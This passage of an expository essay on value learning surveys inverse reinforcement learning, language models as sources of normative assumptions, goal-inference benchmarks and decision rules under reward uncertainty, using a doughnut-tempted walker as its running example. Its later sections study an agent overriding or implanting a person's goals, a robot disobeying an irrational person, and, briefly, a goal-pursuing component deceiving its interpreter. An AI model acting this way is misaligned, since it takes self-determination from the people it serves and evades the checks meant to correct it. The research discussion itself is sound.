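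Under Chalmers's information principle, the number in Alice's program tracks her chance of winning if it rises when Bob looks nervous, and Bob's chance if it rises when he looks confident. Even if we establish that Alice calls when she expects to lose, she may want Bob to win, or she may want money and have the comparison backwards. We still have to decide whether the "less than" sign in her program reflects her goal or is a bug. If Alice were human, we would not have variable names to start from either.

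Alice's case is easier than the walker's in one respect, because her two programs behave differently in other poker hands. With the same cards against a nervous Bob, the first would call and the second would fold. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could find out what a human Alice wants by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but they add that doing this already relies on a huge number of normative assumptions.

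Evidence from the walker's brain could confirm or rule out mistaken belief and habit. Finding a mechanism that compares the value of different meals could also count against the indifferent and greedy readings. Temptation would be harder to separate from preference. We might find a process that makes food more attractive when it is within reach, but we would still have to decide whether that process distorts the walker's goal or is part of it.

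### What people say they want

Speech is part of the walker's policy, as Christiano pointed out, but a sentence can convey what would take months to learn from movements. *Masked IRL* (2025) pairs each demonstration of a task with an instruction in words. A language model uses both to infer which features matter, and training then discourages the reward function from depending on the rest. When the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstration to interpret it.

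If the walker says "I'd like something light for lunch", a program like this could ignore the route and the weather and focus on the food. That would exclude the greedy reading, in which the walker is rewarded for particular movements. But if the walker says this and then eats a doughnut, the program has to treat either the sentence or the choice of food as misleading, and it can't tell which from those two facts alone.

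Stated values can also help us predict values that a person has never expressed. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that we care about far more than we ever act on. Most of us have never had to deal with a scorpion in the bedroom, yet we can be confident that a stranger would not want one there tonight, because we can infer this from other things the stranger presumably values, such as staying healthy.

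On this account, we value many things because we expect them to lead to others. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to every other outcome x that it affects:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam values flu at −100 and no flu at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.2 to 0.05. The vaccine's impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she values the sore arm at −2, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her. An IRL program given only her visit to the clinic might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A helper using that goal would keep vaccinating her even if flu died out.

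The same approach can expose mistakes. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A mistake is more likely if we already know that he hates anchovies. Similarly, if the walker reads food labels and goes for regular check-ups, a concern for health would explain both habits and give the café lunch extra value, so the doughnut would look more like a lapse.

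This evidence is useful but not decisive, because r(o) can be anything. The walker may care about health and also love doughnuts for their own sake. The formula also carries over any error in the values we start with. If we reverse the sign of every basic value, every derived value reverses too, so Miriam wants flu and values the vaccine at −13. Paired with a reversed planner, this reading still predicts that she goes to the clinic. If every basic value is zero, so is every derived one, so the indifferent reading isn't ruled out either.

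De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a helper should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. The formula gives both what this person values now and what they would value with better information, but it doesn't determine which the helper should act on.

Experiments with "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would, give an indirect idea of how well some of a person's attitudes predict others. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that detailed personal information helped models tell people apart, but that the twins' answers correlated with the real people's only about as strongly as height does with intelligence. Results depend heavily on what information the model has. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), correlations for the open model Gemma 4 ranged from 0.55 to 0.86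 when it had all the available psychological measures, but from 0.28 to 0.67 without those most closely related to the answers it had to predict.

A twin can also look accurate without capturing anything specific to the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often had low average errors because they stayed close to what is typical of people. These studies suggest that a helper should be careful about filling in a person's unstated values from a profile. They don't refute the idea that values have a rational structure, because none of them used de Font-Reaulx's formula.

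### Language models as a source of assumptions

*Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* supports Armstrong's proposal with another example besides the chess ones. Armstrong told GPT-3 about someone who grew red in the face and shouted insults, and asked whether this person wished to help the people they were shouting at. GPT-3 answered no. When Armstrong asked whether there was any context in which they might, GPT-3 answered that the insults could be meant to make people aware of a mistake.

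Although these trials were few and informal, they show that a language model can reject the idea that the walker wants to go hungry, because people rarely write about lunch that way. It can also recognise temptation, which people often write about. But given only the turn at the corner, it has no more evidence than we do about whether this walker was tempted.

Armstrong noted that the method works on descriptions, so we would have to make sure that the program's words refer to the right things, as with the variables in Alice's program. In the discussion of the essay, one participant warned that a system with the goal "ensure human flourishing" would have an easier task if it could change what "flourishing" meant. Another replied that this could happen only if the part pursuing the goal controlled the part interpreting it. The answer was that the part pursuing the goal might deceive the interpreting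 part instead.

Human judgement may also be a poor guide. Americans and Indians can explain the same behaviour differently, so a model's assumptions will depend on whose writing it learned from and how its developers trained it. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found such differences between models. In one comparison, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.3-70B tended to attribute what happened to a person to circumstances, while Qwen-32B tended to attribute it to the person's own qualities. Small changes in wording usually left 88 to 97 per cent of answers the same, so phrasing was not the main cause of the differences.

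Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that psychologists discovered many biases only recently. A model trained on human writing may therefore have learned much more about temptation than about failings that people rarely notice.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an error that models and people share. The researchers first asked models to predict how people had chosen between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 0.5 chance of $10, in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

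They then asked language models to infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and people's ranking correlated at 0.98 with a model in which the chooser is rational apart from some noise. For choices between electric shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.87.

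This supports Armstrong's claim that language models absorb human assumptions about goals, but also means that the models' agreement with people doesn't prove they are accurate. Liu and colleagues compared the models' rankings with other people's judgements, not with what the choosers really liked. An interpreter that expects people to be nearly rational will reject the reversed walker, but may also be too quick to treat a daily doughnut as a preference.

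*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes another case of a model inferring too much from a choice. GPT-4o learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency, Tenits, over 26 of another, Tanas. It concluded every time that they preferred Tenits, although they could just have chosen the larger number. The models in the study then favoured that currency in their own choices, almost as strongly as when people really had preferred it.

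### Testing models on people's goals

To test whether a model has inferred someone's goal correctly, researchers need another way of knowing the goal. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 67.5 hours of 54 beginners thinking aloud while using programs such as Photoshop and Excel, and used the narration to label what each person was trying to do. Models then saw still images from the recordings, without the sound, and picked the person's immediate goal from four options. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 71.4 per cent of the time.

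The models were worse at telling struggle from progress. Someone who keeps pressing "undo" may be confused or carefully refining a design, and the models' most common error was mistaking frustration or troubleshooting for deliberate work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected only 9 per cent of the moments when people needed help. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the person's state, such as exploring or frustrated, its accuracy at detecting a need for help rose from 50 to 88 per cent. An assistant that could tell struggle from progress by itself would be much more useful, but a screen recording may not contain enough evidence to do so.

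These labels also depend on assumptions. Yang and colleagues relied on what people said they were doing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the labels before people checked them. Relying on what people say is reasonable for a task like "align these two boxes", but it would be much less reliable for a walker explaining why they got a doughnut.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on goals that the researchers scripted in advance. In 3,477 recordings, 348 people wearing camera glasses acted out the scripts, such as standing over a recycling bin with an item they weren't sure about. People chose the right goal from four options 93 per cent of the time, and the best model did so 84 per cent of the time. When models had to come up with the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55 per cent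 of the time. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise an ordinary need, but not whether it can detect a hidden temptation, because the actors were following scripts.

Some models find the right goals but add others that the person doesn't have. In *PIRA-Bench* (2026), models followed records of on-screen activity and suggested what the user might want done. GPT-5.2 found 84.5 per cent of the real goals, close to the 89.7 per cent that people found. But models also made many false suggestions. The best overall score for a model was 28, compared with 90 for people, who took 15 to 20 times as long. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models planning puzzles in which a robot had an incomplete list of a person's goals. Depending on the puzzle and the prompt, Gemma 4 added goals the person didn't have in 16 to 44 per cent of its answers.

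Newer models may well do better on all these tests. Combining a language model with explicit calculation also helps. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposed possible preferences and estimated how likely the observed moves were under each, and a program then applied Bayes' rule. With GPT-4o, the results correlated at 0.94 with the ideal inference, and the method consistently did better than asking the model directly. But even the ideal inference sometimes left as many as three sets of preferences plausible.

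People face the same limit. *EgoIntent* (2026) used first-person videos that stopped before the outcome of an action, and asked what the person was doing, why, and what they planned to do next. Human participants scored 70.7, about 17 points above the best model on the same clips, but in 32.8 per cent of cases they found more than one reasonable answer about the next plan. A model that always gave a single confident answer would not reflect this ambiguity.

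Mistakes remain the least tested part of the problem. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's guesses improve as it sees more of a person's actions, which helps show whether the model uses the evidence or only guesses what is typical. It leaves for future work the case in which some observed actions are wrong. A model could do very well on the present test and still conclude, after seeing the walker end up at the doughnut shop many times, that the walker intends to go there.

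## How to act when several goals remain possible

A helper that has used all this evidence may still not know whether the walker prefers doughnuts or gives in to them. It has to decide about lunch anyway, and if it does nothing, the walker will probably buy a doughnut.

### Five ways to decide about lunch

Suppose the helper assigns a probability of 0.6 to the preference reading and 0.4 to the temptation reading. If no fact settles which is right, these numbers are only weights for how much the helper cares about serving each goal. The table uses invented values. On the temptation reading, a doughnut is worth 0 this time, because the walker will feel bad about it all afternoon. Regret is the difference in value between an action and the best one available under the same goal.

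| Action | Value if the walker prefers doughnuts | Value if the walker is tempted | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the walker alone | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Lend an umbrella, then leave the walker alone | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Order a doughnut ahead | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Make a café booking the walker can't cancel | 6 | 10 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Bring a café lunch with half a doughnut | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 3 |

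If the helper acts on the most likely goal, it orders a doughnut. This ignores how bad each mistake would be, since wrongly ordering a doughnut leaves the walker worse off by 10 and wrongly booking lunch by only 4. A helper that maximises expected value accounts for this difference and books the café.

If the helper minimises its worst-case regret, it brings the lunch with half a doughnut. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so the helper would do the same even if temptation were very unlikely. The rule does need a short list of goals, because if every reward function stayed on the list, no policy could guarantee less than half the worst possible regret.

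A more cautious helper takes an action only if it is better than leaving the walker alone under every goal on its list. Only the umbrella passes this test, and it is useful in the rain but does nothing about lunch. Adding goals to the list can only rule out more actions. If the walker might enjoy getting wet, the umbrella fails too. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes a less strict form of caution, in which an agent pursues one goal while preserving its ability to pursue others. A helper following this approach would favour a café booking that the walker could still cancel.

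The helper could also ask. Suppose the interruption costs 1 and the helper takes the answer at face value. With honest answers, asking is worth 9 under either goal, more than anything in the table can guarantee. But at the shop door, a tempted walker may say "doughnut". If a tempted walker admits to wanting the café with probability q, asking is worth

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (10q − 1) = 5 + 4q,

which is better than booking the café only if q is above 0.65. To know q, the helper needs an error model for what people say. Asking the evening before might make a tempted walker more candid, but a doughnut lover who misjudges tomorrow's appetite might then ask for the café.

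### Why averaging needs a common scale

Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten doesn't change what they do or what would help them most, but it can change what a helper does when the helper combines two reward functions. If we multiply the values in the preference column by ten, ordering a doughnut has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60, and booking the café has 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40. The helper now orders the doughnut, and any factor above 2 has the same effect. Worst-case regret also depends on the scale. With the factor of ten, lending the umbrella has the smallest maximum regret.

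We can't infer the right factor from the walker's behaviour, because a change in β can offset a change in the factor. A helper can avoid this problem by acting on the most likely goal or by requiring an improvement under every goal, because neither rule involves weighing a gain under one goal against a loss under another.

One remedy is to rescale each goal so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, but the helper's choice can then depend on options nobody would choose. In our example, rescaling makes the doughnut worth 1 and the café 0 on the preference reading, and the reverse on the temptation reading. Ordering a doughnut then has the highest expected value, 0.6. If we add the option of hiding the walker's wallet, worth 0 under both goals in the original numbers, the café becomes worth 0.6 on the preference reading. Its expected value rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76,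 and the helper chooses the café instead.

Attainable utility preservation has the same difficulty, because it adds up changes in how well an agent could pursue many different goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that these auxiliary rewards keep the same meaning when we multiply them by a positive number or add a constant, so the method has to divide by some scale. If we divide by the size of the rewards the agent could attain from a baseline, which is one natural choice, adding a constant to a reward function changes that goal's weight. The choice of a common scale is another normative assumption, and it determines how much each possible version of the walker counts.

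### Robust choice with a partly known reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed the worst-case approach in general form. Each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison between two routes, restricts the feasible set of reward functions. The user also specifies what the reward is for, and a loss L(r, x) that says how bad output x would be if r were the true reward. The program then chooses

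x = argmin over x′ of [max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x′)].

The loss that remains in the worst case is the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that purpose. If it is too large, the user has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how much better one policy is than another for a certain person. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m that the feasible set allows, and reports the midpoint, so its error is at most (M − m)/2. With limited data, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the error exceeds this bound by no more than a chosen amount, with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. The data and computing time required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies all the restrictions by some positive margin.

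One test of the algorithm used a small simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle in its lanes. A simulated person valued these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and preferred always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. From six pieces of evidence, the program calculated that this difference was between −0.62 and 1.02. It reported the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward function consistent with the evidence could have led to an error of 1.64. The actual error was within the 0.82 bound, but the range included both positive and negative values, so the program could not determine which way the person preferred to steer.

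We can do the same for the walker's evening and lunchtime selves. When we applied the method of Kim and colleagues, our limits on how badly each self chose put the café's value between 0.45 and 0.65, and the doughnut's value was 1 minus the café's. The café's advantage is therefore between −0.1 and 0.3. The robust estimate is 0.1, with an error of at most 0.2, but this guarantee applies only if the true goal lies within our limits.

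*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that the feasible set also has a practical problem, because no program can estimate it efficiently when there are very many possible situations, even in some environments with a simple structure. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead starts from one estimated reward function and considers others near it. To minimise worst-case regret, its policy gives each lower-rated option the smallest probability that the regret limit permits, and gives the top-rated option the rest. A helper using this rule might bring the walker a café lunch on most days and a doughnut on the others.

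Averaging over the possible reward functions can introduce bias. In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that worst-case regret is infinite unless we limit the size of the rewards, and that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. They regard the average as a reasonable compromise between optimism and excessive caution. But giving equal weight to every reward function between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before we have observed anything, so they adjusted the set of reward functions to remove this bias.

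For a person who always acts optimally, the average is the reward function of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy reading, at least in the situations the person reached. A helper that plans with this average repeats the person's actions wherever it can. In simulations with reversed controls, Lazzati and Metelli's program behaved much like an imitator. If the person was optimal, repeating their actions in the original environment is also optimal. But if the walker's doughnuts were a mistake, a helper that averages without further assumptions gives them more doughnuts.

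### When changing the person looks like helping

A helper can also raise its score by changing what the walker wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising, where a program persuades people to buy a product and then infers from the sales that they like it. Stronger methods would include propaganda, drugs and coercive brain surgery.

Their model adds a switch to every situation. The person follows their usual policy when the switch is off and perfectly pursues a goal the agent has chosen for them when it is on. The agent sets the switch once, at the beginning.

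Three accounts fit the resulting behaviour. The person may have been rational all along, with a "twisted" goal that is their original goal when the switch is off and the implanted goal when it is on. Or the agent may have taken over their decisions and, by coincidence, made them do exactly what the twisted goal requires. Or their goal may never have changed, and the agent forced them to act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. We can detect this only after deciding which reward function is theirs.

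Now suppose the agent thinks the original goal is almost certainly right, but gives the twisted goal a small probability ε. Leaving a fully rational person alone is worth V, the most they can achieve under their original goal. Overriding them is worth

ε × (value of the implanted goal) + (1 − ε) × (value of the original goal while they pursue the implanted one).

The agent chooses the implanted goal, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose a life has 100 steps and each can earn at most 1. The person's own goals are difficult, and V is 40. The agent could make them want to hum all day, which earns the full 100 and interferes so little with everything else that their original goals still reach 39.8. If ε is 0.01, overriding is worth

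0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 39.8 = 40.4,

which is more than 40. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a very small probability.

Acting on the most likely goal would prevent this, because humming reduces the original goal's value slightly. But it doesn't protect people who make mistakes. Leaving such a person alone is worth less than V, and the agent can gain the difference by implanting the person's existing goal along with perfect rationality. The twisted goal is then the same as the original, so even a helper that required an improvement under every candidate goal would turn the switch on. To stop it, at least one candidate goal would have to include the person making their own decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. The model also has no neutral starting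 point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them too.

### Whether to obey an irrational person

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot serving an irrational person should sometimes disobey. In their model, only the person knows their goals, and they give the robot an order at each step. The robot learns about those goals from the orders, and can obey or do something else. The "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward the robot gains, on average, than it would by always obeying.

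The best robot takes the action with the highest expected reward across the goals that remain possible. Obeying is always one of its options, so its expected reward is at least as high as an obedient robot's. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. A less rational person gives noisier evidence about their goal, so the robot takes longer to learn from them, but it eventually gains more by disobeying.

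These results assume that the robot's model is right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that didn't know about some of the features the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. For example, if the walker visited the doughnut shop to see a friend who works there, and the robot considered only food and price, the robot would learn the wrong goal and confidently overrule the walker. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, infers a goal from each order alone, and checks whether that goal would have led it to obey. If it often wouldn't have, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

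They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. The walker example gives another reason for this. A robot that allows only for random error will mistake the walker's frequent temptation for a preference. It will then obey when the walker orders a doughnut, but disobey and bring a doughnut on the few days when the walker manages to order a café lunch.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the "darker side" of this argument, because a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Both arguments are correct given their assumptions. In a model where only outcomes matter, the robot's own ignorance is its only reason to leave the walker in charge.

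### Inferring only short-term aims

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem through narrow value learning, in which a system infers only a person's immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Ambitious value learning aims to recover a person's long-term values, so that a system could keep pursuing them even after the person's death. *What is narrow value learning?* describes the narrow version as producing the behaviour we want in a limited domain, and gives imitation as its simplest form.

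Christiano argues for narrow value learning in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. People are often unsure or inconsistent about large questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that "what I want" has a single meaning on such questions. It is much clearer that someone wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. Where preferences are unclear, he would be content with a system that does at least as well as the person and makes only improvements that people would reliably recognise.

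He concedes that this may not be enough, because capable machines will eventually make plans that go far beyond correcting recognisable errors. He has three replies. A system could put all its ingenuity into aims that most people clearly have, such as keeping control of their machines and gaining resources. It could correct mistakes in the way people deliberate, without judging their conclusions. And people with good assistants might form sophisticated long-term plans themselves.

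The difficulty remains even for an aim as narrow as the walker's lunch. In the evening, the walker's short-term aim is to book a table, but at noon it is to eat a doughnut. A helper that serves each aim as it arises books the table and then fetches the doughnut. One that serves only the first treats the plan, but not the craving, as an expression of the goal. Restricting the helper to errors the walker would recognise doesn't settle this, because the walker may recognise the doughnut as a mistake at three o'clock but not at noon. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano says it isn't clear what makes a preference narrow. A chess player can have preferences about a move, the position it leads to, the result of the game, and the life that winning might bring.

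### Acting as the person would approve

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes a system that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer rarely has to rate anything, because the system predicts the ratings. Christiano's main argument is that mistakes would do less damage. If the overseer is apathetic, the system will be lazy, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal might work against its user and hide the problem. An approval-directed system can also change its design whenever the overseer would approve.

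The overseer's ratings still have to reflect how much better or worse each outcome is. In Christiano's example, the system thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system drives. The overseer should instead rate a collapse very badly and unnecessary caution only slightly badly. This again requires a scale for comparing outcomes, although this time a person sets it.

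For the walker, the answer depends on when and how we imagine the rating. The walker would approve of a doughnut at the counter, but might approve of the café after two hours at a desk. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* says that a formal version needs definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". These definitions take over much of the error model's role, including determining whether the craving counts. Similarly, *On the limits of idealized values* argues that we are unlikely to get one privileged standard by valuing whatever an idealised version of ourselves would value, partly because idealisation may be circular or leave the answer indeterminate.

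Christiano suggests a few hours of reflection under ordinary conditions, which should stay close to the person's present values, because very long reflection could change their priorities or even convince them that they live in a simulation. He also thinks the exact definition matters less than it seems, because a system with only a vague understanding of people would infer that they don't approve of being killed or manipulated, and would ask when unsure. He expects many imperfect starting points to lead to the same good result in the long run.

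Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, objected that a system might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and kill its users. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction of what people approve of, so the question is how easily a machine could notice that. Ryan Carey added that actions close to what people normally do may be safe, but a system searching for the highest-rated action may find one far outside that range. Even if Christiano is right about killing, his reply doesn't help a system choose between the doughnut and the café in the lunch example, because people would approve of either. Asking the walker leads back to the question of which answer to trust.

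### Giving the person more time, copies or assistants

Amplification makes the overseer more capable instead of modelling their mistakes. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* notes that a person takes part in every round of Christiano's iterated amplification, helped by many copies of the current model. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes simpler forms, such as adding more overseers, or having a language model search the medical literature for treatments that a team of researchers then checks.

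This is attractive because people catch many of their own mistakes when they have more time or help. It also answers Christiano's worry that systems guided by a person's approval have no more foresight than the person. He thinks the person's ability to evaluate decisions needs only to come close to the machine's. They could, for example, take days to evaluate a decision that the machine made in seconds.

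But different kinds of amplification preserve different tendencies. Suppose we ask three copies of the walker to vote independently at the shop door. If each makes a random slip 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If each gives in to temptation 80 per cent of the time, the majority chooses the doughnut 89.6 per cent of the time. Voting makes rare mistakes rarer and common ones more common. Extra time might instead weaken temptation, because cravings fade. An assistant that lists the health effects of sugar would steer the walker towards the café, but one that describes the doughnuts would not. The designer has to choose among these methods, and in doing so judges which of the walker's tendencies are mistakes.

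Christiano answers that the person can make this choice. The process can start with a simple system and a simple overseer, as long as the overseer approves of each step towards a more capable one and can recognise real improvements. This has a significant advantage over an error model that a programmer writes in advance, because the walker can inspect "an hour at a desk after a meal" and object to it. But the walker still has to approve the conditions at a particular moment. The walker may agree on a quiet evening that nobody should choose lunch while standing in front of a tray of doughnuts, then object at noon that someone who has just had dinner can't judge how good a doughnut would be.
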